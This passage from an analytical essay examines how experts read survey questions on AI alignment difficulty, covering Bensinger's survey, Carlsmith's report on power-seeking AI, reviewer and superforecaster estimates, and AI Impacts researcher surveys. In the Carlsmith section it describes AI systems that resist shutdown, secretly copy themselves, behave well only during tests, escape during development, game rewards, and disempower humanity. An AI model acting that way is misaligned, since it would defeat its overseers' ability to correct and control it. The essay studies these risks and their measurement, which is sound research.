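Respondents also compared different worlds. One thought that a civilisation willing to pause for such a huge project would also accept slower or less competitive AI, which would remove most of the risk, and so gave nearly equal answers (25% and 30%). Bensinger had tried to exclude that change. Another thought so much research might find technical ways to stop nations and companies from failing to cooperate. This respondent therefore took the research item to cover disasters such as nuclear war as well, and answered 10%, twice their answer to the intentions item. A third pictured alignment research going "much better" than it otherwise would, instead of the ideal effort.

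Some of this confusion comes from the phrase "as a result of". Suppose a house with faulty wiring and no sprinklers burns down. Most people would name the wiring as the cause, but by the test in Bensinger's note, the fire is also a result of having no sprinklers, because sprinklers would have saved the house. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* (2021) presented the items and asked readers to guess the results. One reader objected that better world governance could also prevent a catastrophe, so it was odd to blame a lack of research. Another agreed, and said the note "completely changed my interpretation of the question" and their answer too. A third reader moved only from 2.5% to 4%. The note therefore cleared up some of the confusion, but its test also puzzled some readers.

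### How far the readings move the numbers

Four respondents gave a figure for a reading they had not used.

| Item | Answer | Reading behind it | Answer on another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions | 50% | Includes futures without advanced AI | About 15% |
| Intentions | 56% | AI does things bad for the future overall | 38% |
| Intentions | 96% | Careless deployers still intended something better | About 85% |
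| Research | 15% | Researchers hand over a blueprint | About 30% |

These are large changes for an individual, and one cuts the answer by more than two thirds, but they hardly affect the overall results. Substituting the three lower figures on the intentions item moves its mean from 40% to 39% and leaves the median at 30%. It is also hard to see how different readings of the question could explain answers as far apart as 2% and 98%. People at those extremes almost certainly disagree about AI, as the high answers from MIRI also suggest.

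The calculation covers only the four people who volunteered a second number, and the commenters were not typical of the respondents. Of the 18 respondents who gave at least one answer of 50% or more, 13 left a comment that Bensinger published, compared with six of the other 25. Bensinger did not know why. Perhaps wording matters less to someone whose answer is 5%, since no reading can lower it by much. The comments show that some specialists have these readings, but a survey would have to ask every respondent to state their reading to measure how common each one is.

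Some of the movement may have little to do with wording. The respondent who gave 68% said that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could easily shift the answer by tens of percentage points. Another found their estimates too unstable to give single numbers, and instead gave ranges of 10% to 50% on the research item and 10% to 90% on the intentions item. When a person's own view varies this much, an 18-point difference between two readings is probably not very precise.

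Still, Bensinger's survey gives more direct evidence of ambiguity than the 2016 survey, where differences in how people read the question have to be inferred. Bensinger's respondents worked on the subject, four researchers had given feedback on the phrasing, and the notes were much longer than the items, but people still disagreed about what counted as research, whose intentions mattered and which world to imagine. The machine learning researchers in the 2016 survey, who got an excerpt from Russell and the words "this problem", had much less guidance.

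A comparison with the survey by Clarke and colleagues suggests that question wording and format can affect the totals too. Their "existential catastrophe due to AI" included war and deliberate misuse, so people with the same views should have given it a higher probability than Bensinger's narrower intentions item. Instead, its median was 10%, compared with 30% for Bensinger's item. Part of the reason may be who answered, since only one of the 43 respondents who gave Clarke and colleagues an affiliation was from MIRI. But in Bensinger's survey, respondents who named an organisation other than MIRI still had a median of 26% on the intentions item. Bensinger pointed out that Clarke and colleagues had offered fourteen answer options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. Clarke suggested that some people had read "existential catastrophe" as extinction,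 despite the definition. The category was also unusual in covering catastrophes from using AI too little as well as too much, and one of the survey's authors conceded in a LessWrong discussion that the instructions should have made this clear. Respondents were not randomly assigned to the two wordings, so the results cannot separate these explanations.

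## Difficulty defined as a comparison between two kinds of AI system, 2021 to 2023

A month before Bensinger's survey, Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy finished *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The report defines difficulty by comparing aligned systems with misaligned ones that people would still want to use. Carlsmith estimated a 40% probability that the aligned systems would be much harder to build. Invited reviewers and a group of experienced forecasters later gave estimates for the same claim ranging from 0.1% to 100%.

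### Six premises

The claim about difficulty is one step in an argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The argument concerns "APS systems" (advanced, planning, strategically aware), which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, and they model the world accurately enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve.

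| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Difficulty | Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth deploying | 40% |
| Damage | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
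| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true, so Carlsmith multiplies them and gets about 5%. In May 2022 he raised this estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new figures for the separate premises, so it doesn't show whether he had come to think alignment was harder.

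The full difficulty premise is that developers will find it "much harder" to make APS systems that are "practically PS-aligned" than to make ones that are not but are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". The second group includes systems that nobody deciding on their release knows to be misaligned in this way. "PS" stands for power-seeking, which includes a system resisting shutdown, hacking into more computers and making secret copies of itself. A system is practically PS-aligned if problems with its objectives never lead it to seek power in unintended ways on the inputs it actually receives.

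PS-alignment is a narrow kind of alignment. Carlsmith imagines an AI running an electrical grid that should supply two towns but, because of a fault in the AI's objectives, supplies only one during certain storms. This behaviour is misaligned and could hurt people, but the AI is not trying to gain power, so it could still be PS-aligned. Practical PS-alignment is also much weaker than full PS-alignment, which would have to hold for every physically possible input. Carlsmith expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult. He finds the difficulty of practical PS-alignment harder to judge, because developers can also limit what a system can do and which situations it meets.

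Readers could easily miss these qualifications because Carlsmith's abstract shortens the premise to a comparison between "aligned" and "misaligned" systems, without "practically" or any mention of power-seeking. Someone working from the abstract could reasonably take the premise to mean full alignment and give a much higher probability than 40%, even if they agreed with him about everything.

### Why a hard problem is not enough

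Part of the case for the premise applies to any technology. Building an email program is easier than building a secure one, because security takes additional work. Carlsmith gives reasons to expect an unusually large gap in difficulty for AI. One is Russell's point about badly chosen objectives. For example, an AI rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-racing course learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect training signal can produce the wrong objective. If every exit in the training mazes has a green arrow beside it, an AI may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits.

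Developers may also fail to understand systems much more capable than themselves, and a system with bad objectives may have reason to behave well during tests. Finally, the harm from a mistake could keep growing. Carlsmith compares a power-seeking AI to an engineered virus that could kill almost everyone, and storing such a virus would require a much higher standard of safety than building a bridge. He therefore includes the level of reliability required in his estimate as one of the things that make alignment harder.

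The premise could be false even if all of this is true. If nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, few people would fly, so there would be few crashes. Likewise, if developers can't stop household robots from killing cats, the robots probably won't sell. The dangerous case is a misaligned system that looks safe or profitable enough for someone to deploy.

Carlsmith's uncertainty behind the 40% has two sources, which he calls "absolute" and "relative" difficulty. Absolute difficulty is how hard practical PS-alignment is for someone who can already build APS systems. He thinks it may not be that hard, since training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. Relative difficulty is how much harder that task is than building a misaligned system that is still attractive to deploy. This gap could be small because tests would expose many faulty systems and the threat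 of liability would deter companies from deploying them. But a company may overestimate its control over a system, or knowingly take the risk because a competitor will.

Three invented cases show how the comparison differs from an ordinary judgment of difficulty.

| Work to build an aligned system | Work to build an attractive misaligned one | Is alignment hard? | Is the premise true? |
|---|---|---|---|
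| 1,000 person-years | 10 person-years | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 person-years | 900 person-years | Yes | No |
| 10 person-years | 1 person-year | No | Arguably |

The last row is arguable because Carlsmith gives no unit or threshold for "much harder". Ten times the work is a large increase as a ratio, but nine extra person-years would be little work for a large company.

Of the seven meanings of "hard", the premise mainly covers effort needed and competitive cost. To judge whether it is true, the two engineers who disagreed about a tenfold alignment tax would only have to decide whether tenfold counts as "much". However, the premise only partly covers competitive cost. An aligned system might be just as easy to develop but cost ten times as much to run. That would be a serious commercial handicap, but it wouldn't obviously make the premise true.

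The premise mostly excludes the other meanings of difficulty. It doesn't distinguish a solution that takes a great deal of work from one that doesn't exist, since either would make aligned systems much harder to build. It is related to failure by default, because a developer who skips the extra work gets roughly the misaligned system, but a gap in effort isn't a probability of failure. The 2070 date also doesn't settle whether alignment gets solved in time. The gap might be huge when the first APS systems appear and small twenty years later, so a respondent has to decide which moment to judge.

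The difficulty figure also depends on demand for AI. On this definition, a fall in demand could make alignment less "hard" even if nobody learned more about how to do it. In an appendix, Carlsmith shortens the argument to three premises, leaves out the one about incentives, and lowers his answer on difficulty from 40% to 35%. He reasons that without strong incentives to build APS systems, a misaligned one is less likely to be attractive enough to deploy.

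### What happens if someone reads it as "alignment is hard"

Suppose Dana agrees with Carlsmith on every point. She thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is hard in the absolute sense. If it is hard, she thinks there is a 50% chance that attractive misaligned systems are much easier to build than aligned ones, and if it isn't, she thinks the premise is false. She therefore gives the premise as written a 40% probability, which is half of 80%.

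Now suppose she reads the phrase quickly, takes it to mean "alignment is hard", and answers 80%. With Carlsmith's other figures, her different reading of that one phrase raises the total from 5.1% to 10.3%, although she has not changed her mind about anything. Carlsmith's own total rose by about as much between 2021 and 2022, when he changed his mind. The increase is not enormous for estimates of this kind, since he reports that his central estimate had varied between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations came to mind.

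The total also doubles only if Dana is inconsistent. The damage premise is conditional on the difficulty premise, and on her reading, half of the cases where the difficulty premise is true contain no attractive misaligned systems. If she expects no disasters in those cases, she should lower her answer on damage from 65% to about 33%, which brings the total back to 5%. People who read the difficulty premise differently can therefore give comparable totals if each person keeps to one reading throughout, though their answers on difficulty would still not be comparable.

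### The invited reviewers

Open Philanthropy collected twelve reviews of the report from philosophers, forecasters, AI researchers and others. In its instructions, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it asked for rough probabilities of "imprecisely operationalized claims" and wanted only a loose sense of what each reviewer believed. Ten reviewers gave a probability for the difficulty premise as written.

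| Reviewer | Difficulty | Damage | Total risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 75% | 90% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 70% | 63% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 12% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 3.5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 30% | 95% | 2% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 0.4% |
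| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.00002% |

The median for difficulty is 57.5%, well above Carlsmith's 40%. A high difficulty estimate does not by itself imply a high total. The software engineer and Kokotajlo differ by five percentage points on difficulty, but the engineer puts the total at 2% and Kokotajlo puts it at 65%. The engineer expected early accidents and the reactions to them to prevent seriously damaging failures, while Kokotajlo saw many ways that useful warnings might not arrive and doubted that society would respond adequately if they did.

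Wallace, a philosopher and one of the reviewers, suspected that understanding an AI's goals is closely connected with understanding how to build an APS system. This argument is about relative difficulty. If both kinds of system require the same knowledge, one is only slightly harder to build than the other, even if that knowledge takes a century to acquire. So the 30% doesn't imply that Wallace thought alignment was easy.

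Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, gave an even lower figure, partly because it seemed plausible that developers could simply select for systems that don't seek power. That reason concerns absolute difficulty. Wallace and Garfinkel could both be right, but someone who saw only their percentages would think they had made the same point with different degrees of confidence.

Garfinkel also restated the argument in different words in the questionnaire, which makes his review unusually good evidence of how he interpreted it. He split the difficulty premise into two claims, that it may be hard to create an APS system that refrains from unwanted actions likely to give it power over people, and that it may be "comparatively easy" to create one that seems useful and benign but takes such actions. Carlsmith replied that the summary as a whole was "basically in line with my intended interpretation".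 In this version, alignment must also be hard in absolute terms, so the case of ten person-years against one would no longer count.

Garfinkel raised a further ambiguity about what counts as "a system". A single neural network could be an APS system, but so could a fully automated company made of many specialised models, none of which plans much by itself. In the second case, according to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, serious misalignment might come mostly from how designers connect the models rather than how they train each one. Carlsmith called this an important point. Two reviewers imagining these different systems would be estimating the difficulty of different engineering jobs. Garfinkel was generally more optimistic about the automated company.

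In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares praised the report as clear and well-reasoned but put the total probability above 77%. Soares gave 95% to a premise similar to the one about difficulty, conditional only on APS systems being feasible, not on strong incentives to build them. As in *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares's pessimism was more about how society would respond than about technical difficulty.

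The reviewers therefore did not all estimate the same thing, but different readings of "much harder" can't explain most of the spread in their estimates, or a gap as large as the one between Thorstad's 0.1% and Kokotajlo's 75%. Thorstad, a philosopher, disagreed about AI itself and wanted a more positive argument that misaligned systems would seek power.

### Superforecasters estimate the same premises

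Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked its superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions, about the premises. Open Philanthropy paid for the exercise. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters completed a survey very similar to the reviewers' in isolation. Good Judgment classed ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. It then moved the questions to a platform where the original 21 could challenge one another and more superforecasters could add estimates. After a last round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

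| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median, working alone, September 2022 | Median after discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Total | About 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Superforecasters gave a higher probability than Carlsmith did that alignment would be difficult, even though their final total was only 1%. If Carlsmith had adopted their 58% and kept his other estimates, his total would have risen to 7.4%. Their total is lower than his because of their estimates for the last three premises, which concern how much damage misaligned systems would do, whether people could contain it, and how bad a permanent loss of human power would be.

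Twenty of the 21 people answered the difficulty question while working alone, and their answers ranged from 5% to 100%. The median was 65% among the AI experts and 40% among the non-experts. With ten people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance, though knowing more about AI may also make the obstacles to alignment easier to imagine.

Some indirect evidence suggests that part of the group read the premise as "alignment is hard". Someone who read it that way should answer high on difficulty and then fairly low on damage. The seven superforecasters who gave at least 60% for difficulty had a median answer of 20% on damage, compared with 45% for the eight who gave 40% or less. One AI expert was certain of the difficulty premise and put the chance of a trillion dollars of damage at 0.001%. The invited reviewers showed the opposite pattern, with a median of 80% on damage among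 the five with the highest answers on difficulty and 50% among the other five.

The samples are tiny, and the superforecasters' pattern has other explanations. The expert who answered 100% and 0.001% may have believed that tempting but misaligned systems would exist and that governments would stop them in time. A different reading of "much harder" also can't explain the whole disagreement with Carlsmith, because it would leave the product of the difficulty and damage figures roughly unchanged. His product is 26%, while the superforecasters' final medians give 14.5%, so they evidently expected less damage, however they read the phrase.

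### Whether a chain of premises pulls the answers down

A common objection to estimates of this kind is that splitting an argument into many steps makes the final probability too low. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and both Soares and Kokotajlo raised it about Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith himself lists two main ways it can happen. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each added premise lowers the final probability.

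Failing to connect the premises mostly affects the answers that come after difficulty. Suppose someone thinks the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and that the difficulty and damage premises each have a 20% chance of being true in a careful world and an 80% chance in a careless one. This person should answer 50% on difficulty, whether or not they connect the premises. If the difficulty premise is true, the world is probably careless, so the answer on damage should be 68%. Someone who forgets the connection will answer 50% on damage and get 25% for the two together instead of 34%.

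The superforecasters' answers fit this. Good Judgment asked them whether multiplying their probabilities gave a different result from estimating the total directly, and for some it did. One AI expert's six answers multiply to about 0.007%, against a stated total of 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, against a stated total of 15%. Both experts gave a higher probability for difficulty than for APS systems being feasible, which only makes sense if they assumed feasibility when they judged difficulty, so the error was probably in a later step.

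A reluctance to give extreme answers should have little direct effect on a median difficulty figure near 50%, because it would pull a belief of 95% down towards 80% but also a belief of 2% up towards 10%. The effect on the total is larger because it compounds over six premises.

Carlsmith replies that using fewer premises has its own danger, since it can be harder to see how many separate things have to go wrong. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, and again as an argument that things will be fine, and got about the same answer each time. In the positive version he gives a 60% chance that aligned systems won't be much harder to build, which exactly matches his original 40% chance that they will be. This is weak evidence that the wording makes no difference, because he deliberately kept his figures consistent and was by then used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

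Carlsmith accepts that the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false, which makes the total a lower bound. Lifland, one of the reviewers, pressed this point, citing systems that get deployed without being even superficially attractive. Carlsmith's own examples include a misaligned system that nobody would have chosen to deploy but that escapes during development. If attractive misaligned systems were no easier to build than aligned ones, the difficulty premise would be false, but a misaligned system could still escape in this way.

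## The repeated surveys of AI researchers and what their ratings support, 2022 to 2025

AI Impacts asked AI researchers its three questions about Russell's problem again in 2022 and 2023. The share who rated the problem harder than other problems in AI rose from a third to 57% in 2022 and stayed at that level in 2023. Nearly 1,300 people answered the difficulty question in 2023, far more than took part in any survey described so far. Their answers are good evidence that researchers find Russell's problem difficult, but very little evidence of whether researchers expect alignment to fail.

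### The 2022 and 2023 results

For its 2022 survey, which ran from June to August, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) or ICML, and 738 (17%) replied. In October 2023 it wrote to people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied, or 15% of those whose email addresses worked. The figures below come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), with the 2016 results for comparison.

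| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance: not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Importance: not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Importance: moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| Importance: very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Importance: among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Value today: much less valuable | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Value today: less valuable | 41% | 30% | 22% |
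| Value today: as valuable as other problems | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| Value today: more valuable | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Value today: much more valuable | 1.4% | 8% | 9% |
| Difficulty: much easier | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Difficulty: easier | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Difficulty: as hard as other problems | 42% | 29% | 30% |
| Difficulty: harder | 23% | 31% | 36% |
| Difficulty: much harder | 10% | 26% | 21% |

In 2023, 1,322 people answered the importance item, 1,321 the value item and 1,274 the difficulty item. The other half of the sample seems to have been asked instead how much society should prioritise safety research. AI Impacts gives no counts for the Russell items in 2022, but 263 people answered the question about safety research that year, so a similar number probably rated Russell's problem. The margin of error on the 57% would then be about six percentage points in 2022, compared with less than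 three in 2023. On the same assumption, the fall in "among the most important" from 21% to 13% is too large to attribute to chance, but the fall in "much harder" from 26% to 21% could easily be due to chance.

The difficulty item has 48 fewer answers than the importance item. Some of the roughly 66 people who had just said that Russell's argument did not point at a real problem may have skipped the difficulty item. If 48 more people had answered and none had chosen "harder" or "much harder", the share choosing those options would have been 55% instead of 57%.

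### Hard, but not more valuable to work on

In 2023, only 31% of respondents thought Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, although 54% called it at least very important and 57% thought it was harder. Another 39% saw no difference in value, and 30% thought it was less valuable.

Part of the puzzle arises because the importance and value questions use different kinds of scale. The importance scale is mostly absolute, since only its top option compares the problem with the rest of the field. A researcher who thinks most open problems in AI are very important can consistently say the same of Russell's problem and then rate it "as valuable as other problems". Only 13% chose the top importance option, compared with 31% who thought the problem more valuable to work on than other problems.

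The difficulty item does make a comparison, so the contrast between difficulty and value needs another explanation. If the same people answered both items, between 26% and 57% of them rated the problem harder but not more valuable. The lower figure assumes the smallest possible overlap between the 57% and 69% groups. The published percentages don't narrow this range, but anyone could calculate the exact share from the anonymised dataset.

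The easiest explanation to test is that some respondents carelessly chose the middle of the scale. The middle option was the most popular answer on the value item, but 30% chose it on difficulty too. Suppose all of that 30% answered carelessly and also chose the middle on value. Without them, 81% of the remaining respondents would rate the problem harder and 19% easier, while the value item would still split almost evenly, with 44% saying more valuable and 43% less. Careless middle answers can hide a difference of opinion, but they can't make the remaining answers lean heavily to one side on difficulty while staying balanced on value.

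Researchers don't generally seem to think the problem is too hard for work on it to achieve much. If they did, we would expect value ratings to fall as difficulty ratings rose, but both rose between 2016 and 2022. The share answering "harder" or "much harder" went from 33% to 57%, and the share rating the problem more valuable went from 8% to 27%. Some individuals may still reason this way, and the dataset could show how many.

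Researchers may also think it is too early, and a smaller survey provides direct evidence for this. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about". Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

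Yet timing poorly explains how the AI Impacts answers changed. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and that the forecast for full automation of labour moved later. Value ratings rose sharply over the same period. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, but the share rating the problem more valuable rose only from 27% to 31%. If timing were the main obstacle, the larger rise should have come in 2023.

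Interviews partly support the idea that researchers expect somebody else to work on alignment. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Many believed that AI companies, governments or society would keep things under control. Researchers who did not want to work on alignment often said that it was not their problem, or that their skills and priorities lay elsewhere.

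Gates asked researchers whether they accepted an argument that highly intelligent systems will dangerously fail to do what their designers intended, and whether they would work on alignment. Fifty people answered both questions. Among those who accepted the argument at some point, 32% were interested in working on alignment or already did so, compared with 31% of those who never accepted it. Gates tended not to ask people about working on alignment if they had rejected the argument, so the 50 are not typical. Still, the result suggests that accepting the argument is largely separate from wanting to work on alignment. The value item is about the work in general, but researchers could easily answer it with their own careers in mind.

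Russell's wording may be part of the explanation too. A researcher can accept that a machine might pursue the wrong objective and still find nothing in the excerpt to work on. Thirteen of Gates's interviewees were potentially interested in alignment research, but almost all said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or better incentives. It seems less likely that researchers found the excerpt unconvincing, because when Field assigned participants one of four short readings, including an excerpt from the same essay, they rated Russell's the most favourably.

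Finally, many respondents may not have thought about the problem enough to have a view on its value. In 2023, only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Someone new to the subject could judge the problem's difficulty from the excerpt, where Russell hints that human values are hard to define. Judging its value requires knowing how many people already work on it and what they have achieved, which the excerpt doesn't cover. AI Impacts could check this by comparing the ratings of people who had thought more and less about the subject, but its published breakdowns cover dates and the risk of very bad outcomes, not the Russell items.

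The evidence doesn't single out one of these explanations, and several could be true of the same person. The gap between the difficulty and value ratings has also narrowed. If answers are scored from one to five in equal steps, average difficulty was about 0.9 points above average value in 2016 and 0.6 points above it in 2023. Value ratings rose more than difficulty or importance ratings, so a summary that reports only that researchers do not consider the problem more valuable than other problems in AI omits the largest change in the data.

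### What researchers took the argument to mean

Gates's interviews are the best available evidence of how machine learning researchers think about an argument of this kind. Gates used the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit, try not to exploit people and avoid side effects. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 95 interviewees who responded to the argument called it valid and 58 called it invalid. At least 18 people therefore gave both answers, which a survey question allowing only one answer would not have shown.

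The interviewees' objections also varied. Some expected developers to solve alignment problems as a normal part of building AI, which is a view about how much effort alignment needs and whether it fails by default. Others thought alignment did not have to be perfect, which is a view about how reliable it must be. Some expected testing to catch problems before release, and some doubted that anyone would write an objective with such dangerous consequences. Others pointed out that humans are not aligned with one another either, and took this as a limit on how bad an AI could be.

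Several of the seven meanings of "hard" therefore come up when researchers talk at length. The interviews can't show how common each meaning was among survey respondents, because Gates asked whether the argument was valid rather than how hard the problem was. One person also sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody checked all of the sorting.

Researchers also seem to accept some parts of Russell's excerpt more readily than others. In 2023, AI Impacts asked a subset of about 650 respondents how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, which is close to Russell's point about King Midas. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance, although Russell argues that any sufficiently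 capable system will try to acquire resources. A respondent who accepts the Midas point but doubts the one about resources would probably take "this problem" to mean the research problem of choosing good objectives, and could rate it "much harder" without expecting machines to seize power.

It is less clear how much respondents already knew about alignment. In Field's survey, 33% had at most heard of "the AI alignment problem", while 47% said they knew it well or fairly well. Only 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment, though 76% had heard of AI safety. Both studies probably have a larger share of people interested in safety than the field does. About a tenth of the people Field invited responded, and 9% of those respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship programme.

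Respondents who don't know the term may still understand the excerpt, though. Field found that 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek things like survival and resources. But 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so people can evidently hold the belief without knowing its name. AI Impacts' respondents did not need to know the term "alignment problem" either, because the three questions refer only to "this argument" and "this problem".

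The label on the results therefore matters. The AI Impacts page for 2023 heads them "The alignment problem". In the journal version of their paper, published in October 2025, Grace and colleagues call the subject "Russell's description of a key concern with highly advanced AI", which is clumsy but much closer to what people rated. They also write that respondents rated the problem as more "urgent" than in 2016, but the survey has no question about urgency. The word must refer to the item about value today, and it treats those ratings as judgements about timing, which the item leaves open.

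In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace reports that test respondents explained aloud what they thought the questions meant as they took the survey. The accounts of the 2022 and 2023 surveys describe this kind of testing for new questions, but the Russell items date from 2016, and AI Impacts has kept their wording so that results stay comparable. Neither account describes how test respondents interpreted "hard" or "this problem".

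The 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire also contains a more direct source, two optional comment boxes immediately after the Russell items. One was for how respondents had interpreted the question, and the other was for the considerations behind their answers. Only a random subset of respondents saw boxes like these. Bensinger's survey showed how useful such comments can be, and even a few dozen about Russell's problem would be better evidence than any of the indirect studies above. However, the published results for the three items include only percentages, not comments.

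### When a question mentions loss of control

AI Impacts tested different wordings of a related question. In 2022 and 2023, it asked randomly chosen groups for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In one version, the cause was "future AI advances". In another, it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023, AI Impacts added a third version, which was the first one limited to the next 100 years.

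| Cause in the question | Respondents, 2023 | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

A catastrophe from losing control of AI is one kind of catastrophe from AI advances, so it can't be more probable. Yet respondents gave it a median probability twice as high, as they had in 2022, when 149 people answered the general question and 162 answered the one about control. AI Impacts suggested at the time that the gap could be noise, since different people answered each question, or an effect of the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge a specific story more likely because it fits one's picture of how such things happen.

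Noise was a reasonable explanation in 2022, but it is much less convincing after 2023, because with samples this large a gap of 3.2 points between the means would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The medians make the effect look bigger than it is, though. The share of people who gave 10% or more was 47% on one version and 51% on the other, and because so many people answer in round numbers, that small difference moved the median from 5% to 10%.

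The wording could have had this effect because mentioning control gives respondents a reason for the catastrophe and probably reminds them of arguments about loss of control, while "AI advances" leaves them to think of a cause themselves. An earlier question may have similarly affected answers to the difficulty item. In the 2022 questionnaire, every respondent had to give a probability for "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcomes three steps before the Russell items, which could have led some to take "hard" to mean "likely to end badly". AI Impacts did not vary the order, so this effect can't be measured, but the extinction results suggest that it would be modest.

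Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven possible AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI whose goals are "not set right" came seventh when ranked by extreme concern. They acknowledge that people might worry about a scenario because it is especially disastrous, especially likely, or both, and that the results cannot separate these reasons.

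The same is true of "important" in the Russell items. Someone might rate the problem very important because it will probably cause moderate harm, or because it has a small chance of killing everyone. "Hard" combines even more things, but the paper contains no similar warning about it.

### How much 57% reveals about expected failure

If someone uses the difficulty item to estimate how many researchers expect alignment to fail, the estimate will depend on how many of them took the question to be about failure.

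Let *s* be the share of respondents who took "hard" to mean research difficulty, and suppose that everyone else took it to mean that failure is likely. Among those who took it to mean likely failure, the people who answered "harder" or "much harder" expect failure, and the rest do not. We can't tell from the other respondents' answers whether they expect failure, so anywhere from none to all of them might.

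The share who expect failure lies between max(0, 0.57 − *s*) and min(1, 0.57 + *s*). It is lowest if as many of the "harder" answers as possible came from people with the research reading and none of those people expect failure. It is highest if as many of the "harder" answers as possible came from people with the failure reading and everyone with the research reading also expects failure.

These limits hold even if people who read the question differently also have very different beliefs. If people's reading of the question is unrelated to their beliefs, the share who expect failure is the same in both groups, and its range narrows to between (0.57 − *s*) / (1 − *s*) and 0.57 / (1 − *s*), again within the limits of 0 and 1.

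| Share with the research reading | Share who expect failure | If reading and belief are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 57% |
| 10% | 47% to 67% | 52% to 63% |
| 20% | 37% to 77% | 46% to 71% |
| 30% | 27% to 87% | 39% to 81% |
| 50% | 7% to 100% | 14% to 100% |
| 57% or more | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

If one respondent in five took the question to be about research difficulty, the answers can't show whether a majority expects failure, and if half did, the answers are consistent with almost any share of respondents expecting failure. Research difficulty is the most natural reading of a comparison with "other problems in AI", so the share who read it that way could well be above half.

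The calculation assumes that there are only two readings, that each person used just one, and that people with the failure reading said "harder" exactly when they expected failure. It also ignores sampling error and careless answers. Most of these assumptions make the item look more informative than it is. For example, adding people who were thinking of competitive cost would have the same effect as increasing *s*, because their answers would also be uninformative about expected failure. The assumption that "harder" means "I expect failure" is particularly doubtful, since someone could think failure is more likely than for other AI problems and still put its probability at only 20%.

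Other answers in the same survey set a minimum for *s*. In 2023, only about one respondent in ten gave a probability of 25% or more to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, so at most about 10% can have thought such an outcome more likely than not. If "failure" means an outcome that bad, then 0.57 − *s* can be no more than about 0.10, and *s* must be at least about 0.47. At least nearly half of all respondents must therefore have taken "hard" to mean something other than "this will probably end in catastrophe".

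This shows that the 57% isn't a measure of how many researchers expect a catastrophe, and the survey has separate questions that measure that much better. The 57% could still reflect an expectation of milder failures. A researcher could expect AI systems to be misaligned in ways that cause accidents, waste money or mislead users without expecting anything close to extinction.

### Who answered, and Grace's reply to critics

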